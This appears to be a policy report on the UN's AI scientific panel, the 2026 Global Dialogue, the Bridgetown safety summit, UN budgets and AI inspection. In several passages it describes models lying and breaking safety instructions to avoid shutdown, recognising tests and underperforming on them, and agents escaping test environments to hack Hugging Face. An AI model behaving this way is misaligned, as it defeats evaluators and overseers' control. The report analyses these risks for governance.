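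The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Bengio won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Ressa won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Panel members promise not to take instructions from any government, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June, the EU's delegate asked how this worked in practice, since many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that members keep their disclosures up to date and that the Panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents, according to the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Disclosure lets colleagues take a member's interests into account, but it doesn't remove those interests. A panel with no links to industry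 would be more independent, though it would probably know less about frontier models.

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the secretariat. His staff support the Panel but do not direct its scientific work, and no UN body reviews or approves its findings.

### What the first report found

The Panel's members divided into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety. Members could read other groups' drafts and join their meetings. They met in Madrid for three days in April and online more than 60 times. Ressa said at the launch that they had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the UN transcript.

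The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. One study found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The Panel also reported that in one set of AI research tasks, although AI agents did better than human researchers at tasks of up to two hours, they succeeded less often at eight-hour ones.

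Some findings cast doubt on the tests themselves. In laboratory experiments, AI models have lied, cheated and broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. A model that can both deceive and recognise tests could deliberately do badly on a test of whether it can help make a weapon, and the examiners might then pass it as safe. This is a serious problem for AI safety cooperation because most proposals depend on testing. The experiments show that models can deceive, but they are weaker evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

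The Panel also concluded that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. Existing checks are poor at catching a model that hides its abilities or intentions, and several agents working together may create dangers that tests of a single agent would miss.

The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer remotely with two malformed packets of data. After the makers of the Firefox browser began using advanced models to look for security bugs, they fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before. Defenders benefited in this case, but an attacker with the same model could have looked for the same bugs.

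The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Studies show that AI is reducing the expertise needed to develop and use a dangerous biological agent, but the Panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood.

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Even governments with experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent examiners assess, and concludes that assurance about AI safety depends largely on the companies' goodwill.

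### How sure the Panel is

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Before publication, each member could read the full text and have any disagreement recorded at the end. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had recorded one, and that no member can veto a view most of the others hold. The Geneva weapons talks have a much stricter rule.

The Panel acknowledges gaps in the evidence that kept it from drawing confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or productivity, the risk of biological misuse, or whether existing rules on AI work. It reports that some experts expect AI to add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while others expect total output to be 5 to 7 per cent higher.

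The findings on safety are harder to weigh. The UN's climate panel gives a level of confidence for each of its main findings. The AI report has no such scale, so a minister can't tell whether the Panel is as sure of its findings on deceptive models as it is of those on exam scores.

Bengio said at the launch that progress could stall or speed up and that governments should prepare for both. But the report's outline of the long term lists self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology" without saying how likely either is. The report also cites a 2015 paper for its claim that methods for keeping control of autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. The claim is almost certainly still true, but an official who doubted it would want newer evidence.

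### Testing models in local languages

The Panel met again in Barbados in November, alongside the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, and published a short paper on capacity-building for the occasion. The paper includes a safety problem that countries outside the United States and China could work on themselves. Many models perform much worse in languages with little written material online, and users can get around the safeguards more easily in some of those languages, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN).

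The July report describes serious errors that a test in English would not reveal. In Tigrinya, which at least seven million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, in information for patients, turned the intravenous antibiotics they had received into insecticides.

The paper proposes that countries build sets of test questions with native speakers. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* supports the idea. In its tests, human experts disagreed with automated results in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Software that grades answers in a language it handles badly may mark a harmful answer as safe.

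A government can test AI models without permission from Washington or Beijing, at least if its citizens can already use them. Getting developers to fix the problems it finds is harder. At the New Delhi summit in February, developers committed to evaluating their models in several languages, but Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* points out that the commitment isn't binding.

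The paper also makes a more doubtful claim about safety. It suggests that countries can avoid many of AI's risks by building narrow systems or adapting openly available models, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Using such systems may spare a country some of the problems of relying on a foreign frontier model, but it would not protect the country's hospitals from an attacker who uses one.

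### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

People often compare the Scientific Panel with the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, began earlier than the Scientific Panel and covers much of the same subject matter.

| | Scientific Panel | UN climate panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
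| Who writes | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | Scientists, many of them government nominees | More than 100 AI experts |
| What governments do | Appoint the members | Approve each summary line by line | Nominate advisers |
| Subject | Benefits, risks and effects of civilian AI | Climate change | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| How often | Yearly, with short papers in between | Main reports every five to seven years | About once a year |

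When the climate panel finishes a report, government delegates go through the summary with its authors and agree on every line. A government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. But the procedure is slow, and it gives governments a chance to weaken findings they dislike.

At the launch in July, an AFP reporter suggested that the climate panel had spent decades describing the science without getting governments to act, and asked whether the AI panel would need to recommend policies. Bengio replied that people distort facts when they mix them with preferences, and mentioned the "political wrangling" over the climate panel's summaries. People who had seen this happen advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart. Governments discuss policy at the Global Dialogue instead, and scientists can campaign as individuals.

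Publishing without asking 193 governments to approve the wording was probably the right choice for a first report. The Panel could hardly have gone from its first meeting to publication in four months otherwise. But it also means that no government has endorsed the findings, so any government can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

The separation is also less complete than Bengio suggests. The report calls for new legal incentives to make companies build safer systems, and it describes a UN-based platform for talks with developers as "one promising option". Both ideas are reasonable, but a government that suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI could cite them as evidence.

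The *International AI Safety Report* is a closer comparison. The governments at the Bletchley summit of 2023 asked for it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says the experts had full discretion over the content. That edition came out in February, five months before the UN report.

The two reports overlap considerably on risk. The Scientific Panel repeatedly cites the earlier report, including for its central idea, the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may act on poor evidence, while those that wait for better evidence may act too late. Because one report draws on the other and Bengio helps to lead both, a government should not count the same warning in each as two independent opinions.

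The UN's FAQ answers the charge of duplication by contrasting the Panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That reply is weak because the *International AI Safety Report* is a series. A better reply is that the Assembly appointed the Panel's members and can question its co-chairs up to twice a year, which gives countries that were not at Bletchley some claim on the Panel's attention. The Panel also covers subjects outside the safety report's focus, such as farming, schools and the survival of small languages.

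Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, writes that AI safety assessments have developed largely in isolation, and she wants the Global Dialogue to help connect them. Bengio and colleagues could sensibly keep the detailed review of frontier risks, while the UN panel examines whether their findings hold in places where few people have done research. The panel would still need to review the safety evidence itself, because some governments will trust a panel they helped appoint more than a report that Britain funds.

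### A yearly report on a fast-moving field

If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The July report's figures ran only to May, which Ressa admitted at the launch already felt like a while ago.

The Panel replies that it can publish short papers and brief the Assembly between reports. It has shown that it can write quickly, but to be timely it also has to choose urgent subjects. Gill told Goldberg that the Bridgetown summit grew out of concern about AI models that had hacked into websites, yet the Panel's paper for the summit was about capacity-building.

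Writing reports faster would solve only part of the problem. Bengio told the Assembly that studies of AI's effects take months or years, and that companies do not wait for them before releasing the technology. Even a monthly report would describe older models in many areas. But a yearly report is often enough for lasting problems, such as models that detect when they are being tested or fail in Tigrinya. Most governments have not yet dealt with the problems described in the first report.

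### What broad agreement leaves out

Ressa told the Assembly that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that forty people who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the most disputed findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The report may therefore understate dangers that worry some members a great deal.

The need for agreement also makes the findings harder to dismiss. Ressa said that differences between countries were not the hardest part and that members agreed on most issues despite them. When American, Chinese and Russian scientists all accept that nobody can guarantee control of advanced AI, a government will find it hard to call the warning a rival's propaganda.

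The co-chairs can go further when they speak for themselves. At the launch, Bengio discussed the possibility that AI will soon design its own successors, and said he didn't know whether it would happen but that the world was not ready. Such warnings are valuable, but listeners may mistake them for the Panel's findings. It would help if the next report described the main disagreements among members and roughly how many held each view, because a government preparing for a catastrophe needs to know how many of them fear it.

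### Catastrophic risk in a wide remit

Only one of the seven working groups deals mainly with security, and it also covers the environment. The July report has a few sentences on biological weapons, the danger that worries many safety researchers most. The Panel decided that the Assembly's ban on military subjects extends to chemical and biological misuse with a military side.

Governments want the Panel to study different things. In June, India asked it to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI. The EU suggested papers on topics including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state groups. The Panel's published plans instead mention the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of AI rules, and uses of AI in areas such as space and finance. The list is not final, but it suggests that members will have to divide their time between catastrophic risk and other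 subjects.

Gill's argument that the dangers are not confined to frontier laboratories is one reason for a wide remit. Another is that developing countries that distrust talk of AI safety may take a warning about loss of control more seriously from a panel that also studies AI in their farming and health care. The first report still raises the worst dangers in its summary, which warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The wide remit has reduced the depth of the Panel's work more than its attention to those dangers.

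### No right to see inside companies

The Panel can consult outside experts, including people who work for AI companies, but it cannot make a company answer its questions. Its account of Mythos relies mainly on material from Anthropic, which built the model, and from Mozilla, which used it to repair Firefox. Mozilla's experience is useful support because it comes from outside Anthropic. But Anthropic chose who could use the model, and the Panel had no right to test it.

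Limited access to companies' models and findings restricts what the Panel can say about the dangers that matter most. Some researchers look for deception by examining a model's internal activity, which requires access that companies rarely give outsiders. If a company found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers and kept the result secret, the Panel would have no evidence of it to review.

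Co-chair Ressa said at the launch that independent evaluators need access to evidence that developers now hold, with protection for users' privacy. Her fellow co-chair, Bengio, called for more public money for research outside the companies. The Panel can argue for both, but only governments or the companies can provide the access. The quickest improvement would be for national safety institutes to share their test results with the Panel, at least in summary.

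### Signs of influence

Praise for the report at the Global Dialogue would be weak evidence that it had any effect. A government citing a particular finding when it adopts a rule would be much stronger evidence. For example, a regulator might cite the evidence that models recognise when they are being tested when it requires developers to give examiners deeper access. A health ministry might cite the work on languages when it refuses to buy a translation system that native speakers have not tested.

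A government may cite the Panel to support a rule it had already decided on, as governments often do with expert advice. A citation would be better evidence of the Panel's influence if it came from a country without a safety institute, which could not easily have learned the same thing from its own staff. The strongest evidence would be a citation by the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel's members, or by China in a rule that restricted Chinese developers.

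Companies and institutes could also show that they take the Panel seriously by giving it unpublished results. Its next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If the section on frontier models still relies on what developers have chosen to release, the Panel will give governments a better summary of public knowledge, but not an independent check on the companies.

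## Whether meetings of all countries produce safety measures

The Scientific Panel describes dangers and leaves governments to decide what to do about them. Governments could begin to do so at two large UN meetings in 2026: the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July and a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November. The Dialogue ended with a summary and the summit ended with an appeal, but neither meeting has yet produced a safety measure that any developer or government must apply.

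### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that, shortly after the meeting, the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, and one news report put the number of countries at 170.

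Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador. He hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments founded the UN in San Francisco in 1945. The Assembly's resolution made a comparable outcome unlikely, because it provided only for a co-chairs' summary.

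After the opening speeches and plenary sessions, participants discussed four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, cultural and technical effects
- AI divides, meaning unequal access to computing power, skills and connections
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including whether national approaches are compatible
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

The programme gave safety substantial time. The safety discussion on the second morning ran for almost three hours, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The sessions on opportunities and on divides had two hours each and took place at the same time, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

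### How much of the summary concerns safety

Safety is much less prominent in the result. The UN technology office's abstract of the summary, on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity. The second is that investment is essential because unequal access to infrastructure, data and skills determines who benefits. The third is respect for human rights, especially the protection of children, and the fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone.

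These four points total about 175 words. Roughly a third of the words concern capacity and access, another third international cooperation, and about an eighth rights. The word "safety" does not appear, and the only two phrases that mention danger, one about weighing risks and one about harm to children, make up less than a tenth of the text.

Counting the words in an abstract is a crude measure, and the full summary covers the discussions in more detail. But CADE finds the same main themes in the summary: divides, capacity, rights, children and cooperation. Three of the four areas of convergence also closely match a theme of the meeting. The safety theme seems to correspond to the point about cooperation, which is a call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" with no mention of what they should prevent.

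The consensus rule cannot explain this mildness, because no government had to approve the wording. The co-chairs could have reported, for example, which delegations wanted a common system for incident reports and which objected. That would have been more useful to anyone planning the next meeting than a list of points that almost nobody disputes.

### What civil society groups made of it

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, praise the openness of the preparations for the Dialogue. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and the co-chairs asked participants what the Dialogue could add to existing meetings. But they see no clear route from discussion to action. Researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed, so another forum for describing them adds little. Aneja and Gupta complain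 that delegates seldom identified who was responsible, whether an AI company or a government using AI badly.

They criticise the United States, which sent only working-level officials, for staying "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue.

Aneja and Gupta mainly propose separating the questions that still need debate from well-documented harms. For those harms, the Dialogue would set out what it expects of companies and governments, such as compulsory disclosures. Because the UN could not enforce these expectations, they suggest it also give regulators practical tools, including purchasing standards and ways to report incidents. These tools are probably the most useful part of the plan. A health ministry can write a disclosure requirement into a contract without waiting for other countries to agree, though the supplier may refuse if the buyer is small.

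On 31 July, five coalitions of civil society groups published a joint assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called the Dialogue an important start but found that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in it, and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They wanted the co-chairs' summary to make precaution the baseline for AI development and to name uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The UN's abstract mentions neither precaution nor bans.

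The same assessment complicates the finding that governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, while most other groups ranked safety first. The five coalitions ask governments to go "beyond technical safety". They count fake sexual images, biased data and attacks on women online as safety failures, and they want tests of how AI affects different social groups. These harms are real, but someone who ranks safety first because of them may not be asking for tests of whether a frontier model can escape control. The rankings therefore do not by themselves show that governments diluted a safety agenda that everyone else wanted.

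### Preparing for New York

By November 2026, new co-chairs were planning the months before the second Dialogue, to be held in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) advised them to build the consultations around the Scientific Panel's findings. There is clearly demand for another meeting, since more than 500 of the roughly 1,500 written submissions to the consultations included a request for the process to continue, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*.

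Most proposals for improving the meetings are about what should happen between them. The five coalitions want a funded working group on faked content, with specific tasks, to report in New York. Aneja and Gupta want permanent regional meetings that help set the agenda. Tech Policy Press suggests borrowing from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns answering questions about their human rights records.

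A review of that kind would suit AI safety fairly well. Each government could report whether it has anyone who can test a model, whom a foreign government should call about an incident, and how it responded to the last incident. None of this would require a treaty. But someone would have to prepare the questions and check the answers, and two ambassadors with other duties could not easily do that.

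### The call from Bridgetown

The summit in Barbados on 23 November was meant to focus on safety. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua. Global Issues reported in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that the organisers had ruled out a negotiated result in advance and kept military uses of AI off the agenda.

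At the end, Guterres asked UN members to work on an "AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) gives the contents he had in mind:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for openness
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can apply all this

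He also wanted governments to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. A near miss might be an AI agent that engineers stopped after it broke out of its test environment. Near misses expose weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, but companies have little reason to publicise them.

It is not entirely clear what Guterres wants governments to finish within a year. He told the summit that they should "develop within the next year" a framework backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. But he told reporters that he was calling for governments to "begin discussions" on one. A government could meet the second request, but not the first, by holding a single meeting by November 2027.

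The proposal also combines some tasks that are much harder than others. Gill presented the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Common terms, a standard form for reporting incidents and shared test methods would fit that description, and willing governments could adopt them one by one. Independent oversight of advanced models would not fit it, because examiners would need access that only developers or their governments can give. Guterres does not appear to have named a body to do this work or proposed any consequence for a developer that refused access. If countries negotiate everything as one package, oversight could delay the easier parts.

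### Who accepted the call

The hosts issued the final declaration, and it is unclear which governments will formally support it, according to Berliner Zeitung. The newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from the US or Chinese government. The UN had expected participants from both countries, but attendance did not bind either government.

The declaration is a political appeal and contains no firm promises of money. Its most specific request is that governments, companies, banks and foundations invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share the processors that run AI, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity.

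Some governments linked the summit to other initiatives. Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call her country launched with Norway, as Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports. That call goes further than the Bridgetown declaration because it includes compulsory tests before release. Macron argued in a video message that AI companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before selling in a market.

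Mottley made a similar demand on behalf of small countries. When asked, she said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wants a "kill switch", a right to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them. A kill switch could stop a faulty system inside a Barbadian ministry, but it would not stop an attacker in another country who used the same model against a Barbadian bank. Barbados is also too small a customer to insist on such a clause alone. A group of Caribbean governments that bought AI services together would have a better chance of getting one.

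### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics can point to the record of both meetings. The Dialogue spent almost three hours on safety, but the abstract of its closing summary does not include the word "safety". The safety summit that followed made its clearest request about investment. One of its roundtables was about access, inclusion and languages. At another session, "AI for Humanity", a minister from the United Arab Emirates described her country's Arabic-language models and a project that uses satellite images to spot threats to heritage sites, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). These may all be worthwhile, but they have little to do with preventing serious harm from frontier models.

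Few governments have a frontier developer to regulate, but nearly all of them want better access to AI, so a meeting of all countries tends to focus on access. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries run together, told the Dialogue that cooperation and capacity-building for poorer countries were "key", and it asked for financing and measurable progress (South Centre, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Governments that hold this view are representing their citizens properly.

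Wider access can also increase risk. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it should spread faster, especially in developing countries. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from that. Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption behind such appeals that more access to AI is always good. They call the technology "brittle and risky" and want governments to ask who profits from its spread. A country that installs AI in its hospitals before anyone there can test it becomes less safe, even if the UN counts this as closing a divide.

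But the number of countries may not be the main cause of the drift, since the much smaller Paris summit of 2025 also moved away from the most serious dangers. The Dialogue's weak summary also does not prove that fewer governments would have produced a safety measure in two days.

### The defenders' reading

The Dialogue brought in many governments that had no other way to take part. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, but this can hardly be literally true. It would leave only 52 of the 163 countries with earlier experience, yet at least 56 of them must have supported the New Delhi summit's statement five months before, since 86 countries supported it and at most about 30 UN members stayed away from Geneva. He may have been thinking of the seven initiatives outside the UN that his advisory body examined,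 since 118 countries had joined none of them.

Having all countries at a meeting is useful only if it leads to safety measures. The best argument that it can comes from three Asia-Pacific specialists, who write in Tech Policy Press that no country can make AI safe without trained regulators, judges, auditors, purchasing officials and incident responders. They want governments to treat capacity-building as the foundation of AI governance. They also admit that policymakers in their region have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk because they are busy keeping up with foreign technology. Mottley likewise called safety and inclusion inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or supervise AI systems cannot protect its people from them.

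The example of incident reporting supports this argument. Suppose an AI agent breaks into banks in several countries, beginning with one that has no response team. The bank there may treat the intrusion as an ordinary fault and restart its computers, destroying the evidence. The next country then gets no warning. A trained team could preserve the evidence, recognise what had happened and alert other countries. A worldwide warning system, even one with well-designed reporting forms, would therefore work badly if many of its members could not detect an incident.

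The UN could build on its existing network for AI capacity-building, which includes 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM (2026). If some of these centres learned to test models or investigate incidents, poorer countries could share specialists they could not afford individually.

### Which kinds of capacity make people safer

Capacity-building covers work with very different effects on safety, though both readings treat it as one thing. Training an incident responder or a model tester is a safety measure in itself, and teaching a regulator to read a developer's test results is nearly one. The safety benefit of a shared pool of processors is less certain, because researchers could use it to test models but would probably use most of it to build and run applications. Lessons in using a chatbot at work may be worthwhile, but they add little to safety unless they also teach people when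 not to trust it.

Capacity-building therefore supports safety when its money and time go to testing, supervision and emergency response, but takes them away from safety when they go mainly to adopting AI. The call from Bridgetown includes both uses. The UN could report how much of its capacity-building work goes to each, which would make it harder for a government or company to present ordinary sales of AI as a contribution to safety.

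Even well-chosen capacity building can't protect a small country from every harm. A response team can help a hacked bank recover, but if a model has helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, the harm may spread far beyond what the country's specialists could contain. Training responders in Bridgetown can't replace testing models in California or Beijing, and the two meetings did least about testing.

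Neither meeting tried to combine the two aims by offering countries practical help in exchange for adopting common tests. The appeal for investment did not depend on anyone adopting a safety measure.

### Signs to watch for in 2027

By the end of 2027 it should be easier to tell which reading is right. These developments would favour the defenders:

- The New York Dialogue in May ends with a short list of tasks, names the people responsible and sets dates for them to report.
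- By 23 November, a year after Guterres's call, governments have published a framework that contains at least a definition of a serious incident and a common test method, and some of them have begun to use it.
- A country outside the network of safety institutes sends other governments a warning about an actual AI incident, and they act on it.
- Low-income countries have noticeably more than the six incident response teams that Gill counted, or one of the UN-supported centres finds a fault in a frontier model that the developer then repairs.
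- Washington or Beijing endorses the framework, or allows its own testers to contribute to it.

The sceptics would be largely right if the New York meeting produced another list of agreed themes and the framework were only a statement of principles. More signatures, speeches about AI or ministers attending would be poor evidence for either side, because governments can supply these without changing what they do.

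The British G20 presidency will provide a comparison with the UN talks. Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in late 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. If the G20 agreed on compulsory tests while UN members were still discussing how to begin, it would be clear that including every country slows progress. If the G20 text used definitions and test methods from the UN talks, defenders of those talks could reasonably claim part of the credit. Both efforts could also fail, which would suggest that the number of countries involved was never the main obstacle.

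Some of these signs will take longer to appear than others. Governments need time to recruit and train response teams, so slow growth in their number by late 2027 would be weak evidence that the meetings had failed. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is a much smaller job, and the second Dialogue could assign it to a few specialists in May.

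## Money, technical staff and the power to inspect

Checking that governments and companies comply with a safety agreement would cost much more than defining a serious incident. The UN has no inspectors for AI and no right to enter a data centre, and in 2026 it struggled to pay the staff it already had. The UN could more easily compare the findings of national AI safety institutes, if those institutes agreed to share them.

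### A budget that arrives late

The UN's regular budget, which pays for the Secretariat but not for peacekeeping, is $3.45 billion for 2026. That is about 7 per cent less than the year before (Navarro, 2026, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*). Guterres has proposed $3.408 billion for 2027, including construction, with 11,150 posts. His reform programme, UN80, has already removed 3,116 posts (Babs-Kufeji, 2026, *Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget*). Washington wants the UN to do less, and a State Department spokesman spoke of cutting more than $1 billion and 4,000 posts (IANS, 2026, *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*). It is unclear how far this overlaps with cuts the UN has already made.

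Late payment does more damage than the cuts. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account*. That autumn the Secretariat had borrowed $250 million from a reserve to pay September's salaries. In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that the money would run out again by the end of August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). China paid its full $641 million on 1 September, and the United States paid $725 million two weeks later. The United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget, or about $4.2 billion including peacekeeping.

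The UN used to credit members with any money it had not spent, even if it had never received that money. The Assembly has changed this rule, at least for a four-year trial, which saves the UN from giving up $420 million in January 2027. Ramanathan compared the change to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

An inspectorate could not work under these conditions. If a hiring freeze or a missed payment delayed its inspectors by two months, a developer might finish training and release a model before they arrived.

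The United States is also leaving parts of the UN. It completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2026, and in the same month Trump ordered it to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. It is due to leave UNESCO, one of the two UN agencies most involved in AI, at the end of December.

### What a testing team would cost

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue have no budget of their own, but the United Nations' first budget proposal for 2026 asked for more money for the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which supports the Panel. Guterres later reduced his overall request to $3.24 billion, according to a revised UN estimate. It is unclear how much of the office's proposed increase remained.

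Britain's AI Security Institute, by comparison, had about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget was roughly 2.5 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so the UN could in theory afford a team of the same size. But member states would have to put that team ahead of work they already expect from a shrinking UN staff, and the UN would have to compete for recruits with AI companies that can pay far more.

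The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is much larger, with around 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million, though only part of that goes to inspections. It collects dues from its own members. A separate AI agency could do the same, which would partly protect it from the Secretariat's cash shortages. Its relationship with its main funders would still be awkward if these were the United States and China, as at the UN, because they would be paying for inspections of their own companies. A fee on developers of the largest models might be a steadier source of money, provided the companies had no say over how the agency spent it.

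### The Global Fund and the 27 centres

Guterres has put more effort into raising money for capacity-building than for inspection. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), he proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. It would help the countries with the least AI capacity obtain a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models over two to four years. In February 2026 he told the New Delhi summit that the target was $3 billion, according to UN News (2026). That is nearly as much as the UN's annual regular budget.

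Contributions would be voluntary and come mainly from governments and charitable foundations, but Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms give between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion in a year, the platforms would need $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower. Other ideas include bonds that donors would repay over many years, and cancelling a country's debts if it invests the same amount in AI.

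Progress on the fund has been slow. In July 2026 Guterres said he would "shortly submit" recommendations for it to the Assembly (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In late November the fund was still only a proposal, and no donor appears to have paid anything in.

Institutions from 19 countries and organisations launched the network of capacity-building centres in Geneva on 5 July 2026, after almost two years of preparation, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. A centre at Fudan helped lead the preparations, with institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere, and took charge of planning a provisional secretariat and drafting rules. By the Bridgetown summit in November the network had 27 centres. Its members plan to create courses, widen access to computing power and data, and exchange research.

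Neither plan is mainly about safety. The fund's four basic needs do not specifically include testing or emergency response, although "skills" could cover both. But Guterres said at Bridgetown that countries should get better at testing AI in local conditions, and the network's courses would be a cheap place to start. Training twenty model testers would cost far less than a data centre, and they could start work before the fund existed.

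### What inspectors would need

An inspector first has to know where companies are training large models. Records of computing use can help, because they put an upper limit on how much training a company could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Running continuously for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they could perform roughly 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁶, this centre would need about ten months to reach it, so an inspector could rule out a violation there by counting the chips and checking that they had run for less time than that.

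But a centre with ten times as many chips could reach the limit in a month, and its owner might say that most of them were being used to answer customers' questions. To check this, inspectors would need logs of what the chips were doing. A developer could also split the training between several sites, possibly in more than one country, so inspectors would have to combine records from all of them.

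Inspectors would also need more access to the model than customers have. They would learn little from ordinary use if the model can recognise tests or hide its abilities. They might need a version without its usual safeguards, and permission to study its internal activity.

Inspectors would also have to start work before a model's public release. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the Scientific Panel described this in a brief that September. An inspector who came only to approve a public release would have missed it. To find out what went wrong, inspectors would need the agents' records and the engineers' account of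 how the test environments were supposed to contain them.

This access creates a security risk. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Inspectors could reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and computers and taking away only an agreed report. But because the company controls those computers, it might show them a different model from the one it uses, so they would need a way to confirm that they were inspecting the right one. Governments would probably also want to reject individual inspectors they suspected of spying. The IAEA allows this, but a government can abuse it to keep out the most experienced inspectors.

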